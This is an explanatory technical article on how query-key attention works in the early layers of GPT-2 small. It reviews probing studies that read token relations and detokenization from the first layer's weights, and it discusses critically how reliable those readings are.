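# What probing reveals about query-key attention in early transformer layers

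## How queries and keys decide where a head attends

A transformer is a neural network for sequences such as text, and most large language models today are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, carries information from one place in a text to another. The network computes two vectors at every place, a query and a key. It compares each place's query with the keys of the others, and the better a key matches, the more information flows from that place. Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

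Comparing a query with a key produces a single number, which does not show why two words match. They may match because they are the same word, because they are next to each other, or because one is the grammatical subject of the other. Researchers use probes to investigate what the comparison encodes. In the narrow sense, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. More broadly, the term also covers calculations on the model's weights that involve no text.

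Much of this work concerns the early layers, meaning the first attention layer (usually numbered layer 0) and the few after it. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each and 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but several groups have analysed its first layer using independent methods, so we can check their results against one another.

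### From token to attention weight

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write out the whole computation for GPT-2. It begins with tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "Libertarian" may come out as "Liber" and "tarian". Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, and so does each of the 1,024 positions that a text can fill. The model adds the two. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

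$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i .$$

This sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

Before attention comes layer normalization, which standardizes each vector using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its own 768 entries:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, describes the step geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes one direction, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives every vector the same length, so all inputs lie on a sphere. Then $\gamma$ stretches the sphere and $\beta$ shifts it. Since $\sigma$ depends on the token and the position together, their contributions to every first-layer score depend on each other.

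From here on, $x_i$ stands for the vector after normalization. Each head multiplies it by two learned matrices and adds a learned constant, or bias, to each result:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K .$$

Both matrices have 64 rows and 768 columns, so the query and the key each have 64 entries, a number called the head dimension. People often describe the query as what a token looks for and the key as what it offers, which is a useful mnemonic but not a research finding.

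The score of position $i$ on position $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query vector and $j$'s key vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

Softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'}/\sqrt{64})} .$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because GPT-2 predicts the next token and must not use any token after $i$. A causal mask sets the scores of those later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors would have variance 64, so scores of 8 or −8 would be ordinary. Softmax over such scores puts nearly all the weight on one token,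 and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves gradients too small for training to progress. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

A head also has a value matrix, which turns each token's vector into a value vector. The head averages these value vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix turns the average into a 768-number vector for the residual stream. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves from the tokens that its queries and keys select. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasized this separation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noting that a head's output is a linear function of its inputs when the attention weights are held fixed.

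### The QK matrix

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that one can skip the query and the key as intermediate steps. Leaving the biases aside for the moment,

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j ,$$

where $\top$ marks a transpose and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix. It has 768 rows and 768 columns, and it turns a pair of token vectors directly into a score. Running a model this way would be very slow, so the QK matrix is a tool for analysis only. The mathematical name for such a function is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of its two inputs. A practical consequence follows: if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores between the parts, taken pair by pair. Most methods for taking scores to pieces depend on this.

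A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take two tokens with the vectors $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$, and the QK matrix

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $W_{QK}$ correspond to the query and the columns to the key, so the only nonzero entry pairs the first coordinate of the querying token with the second coordinate of the token it queries. The first token's score is $x_1^\top W_{QK}\, x_2 = 2$ for the second token and 0 for itself. The second token's scores are both 0. Softmax turns the first token's scores into attention weights of $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ on the second token and $1/(e^2+1) \approx 0.12$ on itself.

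| Querying token | Score on first | Score on second | Weight on first | Weight on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, (1,0) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Second, (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"First" and "second" are only labels, not positions in the text. Under a causal mask, the first token would have to come after the second to attend to it. The first token matches the second but not the reverse, which is possible because a QK matrix need not be symmetric. A token with a score of 0 can still receive attention. The second token's scores are all 0, so it spreads its attention evenly.

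This QK matrix comes from a head of dimension 1, with $W_Q = (2\;\,0)$ and $W_K = (0\;\,1)$, so dividing by $\sqrt{1}$ changes nothing. Using $W_Q = (1\;\,0)$ and $W_K = (0\;\,2)$ would give the same product, because multiplying the queries by any nonzero constant and dividing the keys by it leaves the product unchanged.

The small head dimension limits the rank of the QK matrix, which is the number of independent directions that survive multiplication by it. In GPT-2 small, $W_K$ maps 768 numbers to 64, and $W_Q^\top$ maps those 64 back to 768 without recovering what was lost. The rank of the QK matrix is therefore at most 64, although its size would allow 768. Molina concludes that at least 704 dimensions of the input space contribute nothing to a head's queries. Biases aside, a vector lying wholly within those dimensions scores every key at zero and so attends to all of them equally. The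 same holds on the key side, where a vector can lie in directions that don't affect its score with any query in that head.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, identified this low rank as a limit on what attention can express. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, note that a head cannot compute even the simplest comparison, the dot product of two full token vectors. They also trained six-layer transformers to infer an unknown linear function from examples in the prompt, and the models failed until the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. That task needs every input dimension, but language may well not, so the experiment does not show that the head dimension in GPT-2 is too small. The low rank mostly helps probing, because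 training has had to settle on at most 64 pairs of directions for each head to compare, and one can try to find out which.

### What softmax ignores

Add the same number $c$ to all the scores of one query, and the attention weights stay as they were:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'} + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}} .$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, which *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem. Scores of 102 and 100 therefore give the same weights as scores of 2 and 0, namely 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the scores does change the weights, because it changes the differences. Doubling the toy scores to 4 and 0 raises the larger weight to 0.98.

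The result settles which biases count. With them included, the score has four terms:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top b_K .$$

The last two terms do not contain $j$, so for a given query they add the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels them. The key bias $b_K$ appears only in these terms, so it has no effect on attention. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and confirmed it in experiments on language tasks. Kamoda and colleagues call the key bias "completely meaningless". *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) observes that a model could leave these parameters out. GPT-2 small has 768 of them per layer, or 9,216 in all. The normalization constant $\beta$ on the key side cancels for the same reason.

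The query bias adds the term $b_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, which raises or lowers a key's score by the same amount for every query, so a head can favour certain tokens or positions regardless of which token is querying. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query or key biases, so they lack this term.

A query's scores can all shift up or down by the same amount without changing where the head attends, so a score of 5 from one query and a score of 3 from another do not show that the first match is stronger. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights are not comparable between queries, and they know of no clearly right way to normalize them. Scores for different keys can still be compared within a single query.

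### Why the first layer is the easiest to read

In the first layer of GPT-2 every input is the normalized sum of a known token embedding and a known position embedding. Any score there depends on two tokens and their two positions, and on nothing else in the text. One can calculate it from the weights without running the model on a single sentence. (The attention weight does depend on the rest of the text, because every earlier token takes part in the softmax.)

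Elhage and colleagues used this to build what they call the QK circuit of a first-layer head. They place the token embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column per token, on both sides of the QK matrix:

$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_E .$$

The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the score that one token gives another. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with one or two layers that contained only attention. These models kept position out of the residual stream, so the researchers could normalize each token embedding in advance and then ignore normalization. GPT-2 adds position into the same vector, which makes its first layer somewhat harder to analyze. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table also has about 2.5 billion entries per head, far too many to read through, so researchers have to search or summarize it.

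From the second layer on, the inputs are mixtures. The residual stream now holds the embedding $x$ plus whatever the first layer's heads have written, $o$, and the score expands accordingly:

$$(x_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}\, (x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK} o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} o_j .$$

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses an expansion of this kind to study which earlier heads feed which later ones. With 12 earlier heads counted separately, a single score already has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Every $o$ depends on where the earlier heads attended, and therefore on the text. GPT-2 also has feed-forward blocks between its attention layers, and their nonlinear step does not expand in this way.

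The extra terms can fully determine where a head attends. Elhage and colleagues found second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, that attend to the token following an earlier copy of the current one. After "A B … A", such a head attends to B. Although nothing in B's embedding resembles A, the match works because a first-layer head has already copied information about A into B's position, where it becomes part of the key.

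Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found the same pattern in a far larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model normally completes with "Sally". The key at "Sally" has a component that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that component in a chosen set of heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. The word "Sally" acquires this component only from its context, so a table of raw embeddings would not contain it.

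Some models have a more complicated first layer. O'Desky (2026) points out in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* that attention like GPT-2's uses the same bilinear form at every distance, while a head with rotary position encoding uses a different one for each distance.

### What researchers can probe

The computation offers four places to take a reading, each suited to a different question.

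- Weights: which pairs of tokens or positions would this head score highly, whatever the text?
- Query and key vectors: what information about a token is available to the comparison?
- Scores: how well does this query match that key, before the keys compete?
- Attention weights: where does the head attend in this particular text?

Probing one part of the query-key computation can give a misleading picture of the others. The weights cover every possible pair of tokens, including millions that never occur together in real text. A classifier may recover a property from the key vectors even though no query has a component along the direction that encodes it, in which case the property doesn't affect attention. Raw scores include the offset $x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$, which varies by query, so a classifier given scores from many queries can learn something about the querying token that softmax removes.

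Attention weights are the easiest of the four to obtain and picture, but they are computed last. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the weights don't show why the model attended to a given token. Kamath and colleagues add that the reason may lie partly in the tokens it did not attend to. In the toy case, scores of 2 and 0 gave a weight of 0.88. Scores of 0 and −2 give the same weight, but then it results from the other token's negative score rather than from a positive match.

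## Reading token relations from the first layer's weights

A first-layer attention score depends on two tokens and their positions. A token relation is a head's preference for one token given another, regardless of their positions. For example, when the querying token is "life", a head may score "wild" above "banana".

The words "given another" matter, because a head can also favour some token for every query alike. Write $s(a,b)$ for the score that token $a$ gives token $b$, and split it into

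$$s(a,b) = r(a) + c(b) + m(a,b) .$$

Here $r(a)$ is the average of $a$'s scores over the whole vocabulary, $c(b)$ is how far $b$'s average score is above or below that of other tokens, and $m(a,b)$ is the remainder. Softmax cancels $r(a)$. $c(b)$ is a preference for $b$ that is the same for every $a$, like the one the query bias produces. Only $m(a,b)$ depends on the pairing, so evidence for a token relation must come from $m(a,b)$.

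Three kinds of relation come up in readings of the first layer.

- Same token: "time" gives its highest score to "time".
- Preceding token: "life" gives a high score to "wild", which often stands just before it.
- Associated token: "world" gives a high score to "Churchill", because the two words turn up in texts on the same subject.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea for small theoretical models. It treats a relation as a set of token pairs and allows a QK matrix to match tokens in two ways. The identity matrix $I$ matches each token with itself, and a second matrix, $C$, maps each token's embedding to that of its partner. If all embeddings have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, $e_a^\top I\, e_b$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 otherwise, while $e_a^\top C\, e_b$ is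 1 only when they are partners. $C$ can be symmetric for associations by topic, which work in both directions, but it must be asymmetric for a preceding-token relation, since "wild" comes before "life" far more often than after it.

GPT-2 can only approximate such matrices. Its 50,257 embeddings cannot all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions, and the QK matrix has rank at most 64. Variants of one word, such as "time" and "Time", also have similar embeddings, so a head that scores one highly will usually score the other highly too.

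### The whole table at once

Elhage and colleagues built the full table of token-to-token scores only for models with one or two layers. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to every layer of full GPT-2 models, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Because the inputs beyond the first layer are no longer embeddings, Dar and colleagues assume that the model's internal vectors can still be described by their dot products with the vocabulary embeddings, and they rewrite the scores in those terms. This strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they use its transpose because people read only the largest entries of such a table, and the transpose is more accurate when the other entries are dropped. When they kept only the 1,000 largest entries, dot products of random vectors had a cosine similarity to the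 true ones of 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the standard pseudo-inverse.

They then chose a few heads by hand and printed the highest-scoring pairs. In one first-layer head of GPT-2 medium, every pair is two numbers, such as 59 and 27. A head in layer 17 pairs legal words ("legal" with "sentencing", "subpoena" and "lawyers"), and one in layer 22 pairs surnames with pieces of surnames.

Ranking pairs across the whole table compares scores from different queries, so a token with a high $r(a)$ can fill the list even though softmax cancels its advantage. The ranking also picks up standing preferences for particular tokens. In a layer-16 head, "hindsight" pairs with "regret"-like words such as "hesitate", which makes sense, but also with "didn", "Jinn" and "ECA". That looks more like a large $c(b)$ than a relation.

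Dar and colleagues ran one comparison with a baseline. A QK matrix is a sum of simple pieces, one for each head dimension, and each piece pairs one query direction with one key direction. They listed the top 100 tokens for each direction and counted how many tokens the two lists in a pair shared. The lists overlapped much more for true pairs than for pairs shuffled within the layer. This is good evidence that queries and keys correspond in vocabulary terms, but the measure only counts tokens common to both lists, so it would miss a direction for "life" paired with a direction for "wild".

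### One noun at a time

Molina built on this work with a probe of GPT-2 small that reads the table one row at a time. The inputs were the 100 most common nouns in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, and the probe covered layers 0, 5 and 11. It has three steps:

1. Apply the layer's own normalization, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, to the embedding of every vocabulary item. Call the result $n_b$ for token $b$.
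2. Multiply the normalized embedding of one noun, $n_a$, by the QK matrix of one head.
3. Take the dot product of the result with every $n_b$, and list the tokens with the largest values.

The quantity being ranked is therefore

$$s(a,b) = n_a^\top W_{QK}\, n_b .$$

Since $a$ stays fixed within a list, $r(a)$ adds the same amount to every entry and cannot affect their order, which softmax preserves.

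Normalization also removes a distortion caused by embedding length. Dar and colleagues omit it on the grounds that it changes only a vector's length, but length affects how scores rank. Molina found that the longest raw embeddings in GPT-2 small belong to odd tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and the shortest to "at", "in" and "on", so raw dot products exaggerate the scores of rare tokens. McCormick (2025) uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, in a similar probe, first on the early layers of BERT, an older language model, and then on GPT-2. The probe multiplies a token's embedding by a matrix that describes the head's matching pattern, then compares the resulting query-side vector with the vocabulary embeddings.

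Molina prints the top three keys for "time", "life" and "world" in each head. Six of the twelve layer-0 heads give a fair idea of the range:

| Head | "time" | "life" | "world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time, time, Time | Life, life, life | World, world, world |
| 7 | Show, bed, Movie | pro, wild, Wild | Disc, West, West |
| 3 | space, lunch, mid | augh, ertain, ough | under, Nether, Fort |
| 2 | cinematic, Priest, priest | Notre, fetal, abortion | 1914, Churchill, 1916 |
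| 0 | Level, an unreadable token, offenders | battery, Battery, Battery | legraph, Vers, Malf |
| 6 | Rated, chirop, u | Fukushima, chirop, ulic | ipt, u, Meta |

Same-token matching is the clearest result. For all three nouns, heads 1, 5 and 10 return only forms of the noun itself. The apparent repeats are different tokens, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. A given token has a 1 in 50,257 chance of coming first in a random ordering of the vocabulary, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The second and third entries add little evidence, however, since variants of a word have similar embeddings and tend to rank high together.

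Molina suggests that these heads may serve to find repetition. That would make them duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. But a token in GPT-2 can also attend to itself, and the probe scores that match the same as a match with an earlier copy. A head that mostly attends to its own position would therefore produce the same lists. Only the position embeddings could separate the two cases, and the probe leaves them out.

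Head 7 gives the best evidence of a preceding-token relation. Its keys for "time", "life" and "world" include tokens that complete the words "Showtime", "bedtime", "wildlife", "Discworld" and "Westworld". Head 3 does something similar for "time" and "world" ("lunchtime", "underworld"), but its keys for "life" are fragments that don't form any obvious words. Molina proposes that such heads help determine what a word means, since the "time" in "Showtime" differs from the "time" in "spacetime". They could also help join words that the tokenizer has split, which researchers call detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues separate the token and position parts of first-layer attention and conclude that the token part alone is not enough for detokenization.

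The evidence for the third kind of relation comes mainly from head 2, which links "world" to 1914, 1916 and Churchill, presumably because of the world wars. The pairing of "life" with "fetal" and "abortion" also fits, but the pairing of "time" with "cinematic" and "Priest" does not obviously fit.

The other six heads (0, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11) are hard to label with one relation that covers all three nouns. Head 0, for example, returns "battery" for "life", which Molina counts as a preceding token, but "Level" and "offenders" for "time". So about half of the heads get at least a tentative label.

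### How far the lists can be trusted

With 100 nouns and 12 heads, layer 0 yields 1,200 lists, but the table shows only 36, and Molina does not report how many of the rest fit the same labels. This omission matters a great deal for head 2. It probably matters little for heads 1, 5 and 10, because it would be strange if same-token matching held for the three nouns shown and failed for most others.

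The labels are also judgments by eye, which are risky when the categories are loose. "Priest", "Notre" and "abortion" could suggest that head 2 has a Catholic theme. Head 11's top keys for "time" include "a", which can precede "time" in English, but that one match isn't enough to call it a preceding-token head. So many words can precede "time", or share a topic with "life", that some will appear even in lists with no pattern.

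To measure how often people find a relation by chance, one could combine the query matrix of one head with the key matrix of another, then ask people to label lists from the real and mismatched products without knowing which is which. The preceding-token relation could be tested without people, using corpus counts to check whether the listed tokens come before the noun more often than other tokens of similar frequency. The probe includes neither check. Swapping query and key would also help. If head 7 encodes order, the score should be much higher with "life" as the query and "wild" as the key than the other way around, whereas a shared topic should produce a smaller difference.

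A single row also cannot separate the standing preference $c(b)$ from $m(a,b)$. For example, the fragment "chirop" appears in head 6 for both "time" and "life". It is hard to think of a relation that links it to both nouns, so it seems more likely that head 6 scores "chirop" highly for many queries. Subtracting each key's average score over the 100 nouns would have removed most of this effect.

The query bias belongs to the same term. Molina's account of attention includes this bias, but the published steps for the query-key probe include only multiplication by the QK matrix. Bias terms appear only in the companion probe of the value and output matrices, so the lists, as described, omit $b_Q^\top W_K\, n_b$. This omission doesn't affect the search for relations, because the expression is not part of $m(a,b)$, but the listed tokens may not be the ones the head would score highest when the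 model runs.

The missing position embeddings widen that gap. GPT-2 normalizes the sum of the token and position embeddings, so the actual input at "life" differs from $n_a$ in direction as well as scale. Molina's abstract reports clear attention patterns in early layers. This is somewhat stronger than the evidence, because the probe ranks scores without measuring attention, and layer 0 is the only early layer it covers.

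### The sphere picture

Molina pairs the probe with a geometric account of attention. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, normalization places its inputs on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. The raw embeddings have an average length of only 3.96, so normalization lengthens them, almost without changing their direction. In Molina's account, the QK matrix then transforms the sphere so that, when the transformed copy is laid over the original, related words come close together and unrelated words stay apart.

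The dot product measures closeness here for a simple reason. If $q$ is the transformed query, then

$$\lVert q - n_b \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert n_b \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot n_b .$$

When every $n_b$ has the same length, the vectors lie on a sphere and the key with the largest dot product is also the nearest. But $\gamma$ stretches the sphere and $\beta$ shifts it, so the lengths differ and the equivalence is only approximate. In the notes to the published code, Molina accordingly describes keys and queries as lying on an ellipsoid. The QK matrix has rank at most 64, so it flattens the sphere into at most 64 of the 768 dimensions rather than rotating it onto itself.

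The layer-0 table tests this account only weakly. Any QK matrix, even a random one, will bring some tokens closest to "time", so if "related" just means "close after the transformation", the claim is true of every matrix. The claim is informative only if we decide in advance which words count as related. Same-token matching comes closest to meeting this condition, because we can tell that "time" and "Time" are the same word without seeing the lists, and heads 1, 5 and 10 do match tokens this way. But the score formula predicts the same lists without assuming a sphere. Testing the geometry would require comparing the lists with and without normalization, or finding an effect of distance that the dot product alone would not predict. For now, the sphere is a helpful way to picture the computation, but the table provides no separate evidence for it.

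### Why deeper layers look silent

At layers 5 and 11, Molina found no meaningful patterns in the query-key lists. For example, head 0 in layer 5 lists "depend", "annot" and "reason" for "time". A few lists in layer 11 look sensible in isolation, such as head 8's "spiritual", "metaphysical" and "bio" for "life", but the same head also lists "metaphysical" for "time" and "world". Molina suggests that these layers detect more complex patterns. That may be right, but the probe could miss even simple patterns because it gives these heads vectors unlike those they normally receive.

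By layer 5, the residual stream contains the output of five layers of attention and feed-forward blocks as well as the original embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the original embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first feed-forward block and ran the model on 3,000 documents. The average prediction error, or loss, went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better without the embedding. The later layers evidently get their information about each token from the first layer's output.

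The same work shows how much a reading of the weights can depend on the choice of inputs. Head 7 of layer 10 attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, then lowers that prediction. For the query, McDougall and colleagues used the vector that the model uses to predict a token. For the key, they used the first feed-forward block's output for a token, with attention switched off so that no other token could contribute. With these inputs, 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary scored highest with themselves. When the researchers used feed-forward outputs on both sides, the matching token ranked much lower with the same weights. They caution that even the better choice of inputs does not fully reproduce how the head behaves in the running model.

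McDougall and colleagues identify head 10 of layer 11, which appears in Molina's layer-11 table, as a second head that suppresses copies in this way. For the query "time", the table's top keys include "code" and "ing" but not "time" itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, so Molina's query vectors are roughly the right kind for this head. The mismatch more likely comes from the keys, which are raw embeddings. At least one of the deeper heads that seem to show no clear pattern in the table therefore has a fairly simple matching rule.

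Molina also split the QK matrices into singular vectors, which come in pairs of a query-side and a key-side direction. In head 0 of layer 0, one pair linked "self", "class" and "import" to "Python", and another linked "Video" and "minutes" to "Nikon" and "camera", but no head had an overall speciality. In the last layer, the query-side vectors formed themes, such as punctuation in head 0 and gender in head 1, while the key-side vectors showed no clear pattern. The inputs could explain this difference too. Near the end of the model, a query contains much of the upcoming prediction, which the embedding matrix can decode, while the keys may carry information about their tokens in the form that the first feed-forward block gave it.

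Reading deeper layers in terms of the vocabulary is even harder in newer models such as Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, which use separate matrices for embedding and predicting tokens. In a second post, McCormick (2025) doubts whether the method can work for them. The first layer does not have this problem because its inputs come from the embedding matrix. For deeper layers, an update by Anthropic's interpretability researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that does not use the vocabulary. It breaks queries and keys down into features, which are learned directions that each represent some property of the input, plus a bias and a remainder that the features do not capture. This method requires running the model on a text to find out which features are active.

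## Separating the effect of a token from the effect of its position

First-layer attention scores in GPT-2 depend on position embeddings as well as tokens, so a table of token pairs accounts for only part of each score. Kamoda and colleagues divide the score into six terms, some of which compare only tokens and some only positions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) turns a similar division into a product of how much a head favours a position and how much it favours the token there.

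Kamoda and colleagues developed their method to examine the detokenization hypothesis, according to which the early layers of a language model join the pieces of a word or name into one representation that later layers use. The term dates from 2022, when Elhage and others found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split the word in two. Lad and others later used it to name the first stage of a model's processing. Most of the earlier evidence came from running models on chosen inputs. Kaplan and others, for instance, fed multi-token words to a model and checked whether they could recover the original tokens from a single internal vector.

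Suppose attention helps with this joining, and the text contains "sapiens", which GPT-2 splits into " sap" and "iens". A head at "iens" then has to attend more to " sap" than to other tokens, and more to the " sap" directly before it than to one from two paragraphs earlier. The token embeddings can produce the first difference, but the second has to come from the position embeddings.

### The six terms

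The derivation starts with layer normalization. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, so a single matrix $M$ can do both. Only the division by the standard deviation changes from one input to the next. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of the entries of $e_i + p_i$. The normalized input is then

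$$x_i = M\,\frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i} + \beta .$$

When this goes into the query and the key, $M$ merges with the weight matrices and $\beta$ with the biases. One matrix and one vector now describe everything about the head that affects attention:

$$A = M^\top W_Q^\top W_K M, \qquad u = M^\top W_K^\top (W_Q\beta + b_Q).$$

$A$ is the QK matrix with the fixed part of normalization built in, and $u$ combines the query bias with the query-side $\beta$. Without the parts that softmax cancels, the score is

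$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^\top A\,(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{u^\top (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j} .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms from the first fraction and two from the second.

| Term | Formula | What it compares or favours |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{ee}$ | $e_i^\top A\, e_j / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | querying token with key token |
| $T^{pp}$ | $p_i^\top A\, p_j / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | querying position with key position |
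| $T^{pe}$ | $p_i^\top A\, e_j / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | querying position with key token |
| $T^{ep}$ | $e_i^\top A\, p_j / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | querying token with key position |
| $T^{e}$ | $u^\top e_j / \sigma_j$ | certain key tokens, whatever the query |
| $T^{p}$ | $u^\top p_j / \sigma_j$ | certain key positions, whatever the query |

Kamoda and colleagues call the first four terms "comparison terms" and the last two "self-assertion terms." The six terms add up exactly to the score, apart from the part that doesn't affect the softmax output.

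$T^{e}$ contains only part of a head's tendency to favor certain tokens regardless of the query. If the average token embedding $\bar e$ is not zero, $T^{ee}$ also contains a component, $\bar e^\top A\, e_j/\sigma_i\sigma_j$, that ranks keys in the same order for every querying token, as a bias would.

$\sigma_j$ still depends on both the token and its position, but the two kinds of embedding are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is close to the sum of their variances. Kamoda and colleagues report that their average covariance, ignoring sign, is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. The position embeddings have nearly constant variance except at the first and last positions, so moving a token between other positions hardly changes its $\sigma_j$.

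### Which tokens "iens" matches

To examine the token term, Kamoda and colleagues took words and names that GPT-2 splits in two, fixed the second piece as the query, and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by $T^{ee}$. For "iens" in head 7, " sap" ranks first and "Al" second, completing "sapiens" and "Aliens", while " al", with a leading space, ranks fifth. Head 4 also ranks " sap" first, and for "tarian" it ranks "Liber" first and " Liber" second.

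Names and compounds behave similarly in head 7:

- " Einstein" matches " Albert" and "Albert" in the top two places.
- " Korea" matches forms of "North" in the first two places and forms of "South" in the next two.
- " chloride" matches " aluminum" first, with " copper", " vinyl", " sodium" and " platinum" all in the top eight.

These are selected examples, and the exact ranks aren't fully reliable. Kamoda and colleagues print two different rankings for " Jackson" in head 7, one led by " Peter" and the other by " Michael". Both lists contain much the same famous Jacksons, so the relation itself still looks sound.

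The pairs also include whole words that often appear together, such as "North Korea" and "Albert Einstein", not just pieces of split words. For " century", head 7 ranks " 21" first. In ordinary text, "21st century" has "st" between the two, so the match probably reflects tokens that appear near each other, not necessarily next to each other.

In a heatmap of head 1's $T^{ee}$ values, the diagonal is bright, meaning that tokens score highest with themselves, and the values range from −47 to 127. Head 7 has no bright diagonal, and its values range from −35 to 31. After the scores are divided by 8, just before softmax, the top value is about 16 in head 1 and about 4 in head 7. A repeated token in head 1 can therefore outweigh almost any preference for position. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that heads with a bright diagonal are unlikely to do much detokenization, which normally requires attending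 to a different token.

### The bigram test

Kamoda and colleagues then systematically compared the token scores with counts of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For each possible querying token, they scored all 50,257 keys and looked up how often each key directly precedes that token in the corpus. They summarized the agreement with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the score threshold changes. For "iens", for example, the AUROC is roughly the probability that the token before a random occurrence of "iens" outscores a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

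For "iens" alone, head 7 reaches 0.90 and head 1 reaches 0.57. Averaged over all querying tokens, the heads rank as follows.

| Head | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

This improves on judging lists by eye because the corpus determines what counts as a match and the measure covers every token. But word frequency could account for some of the result. Common words such as "the" and "of" precede many tokens, and the measure weights each pair by its count, so a head that scored common words highly for every query would do well without encoding any pairs. A ranking by frequency alone would show how much of the 0.88 depends on pairing, but Kamoda and colleagues don't report one.

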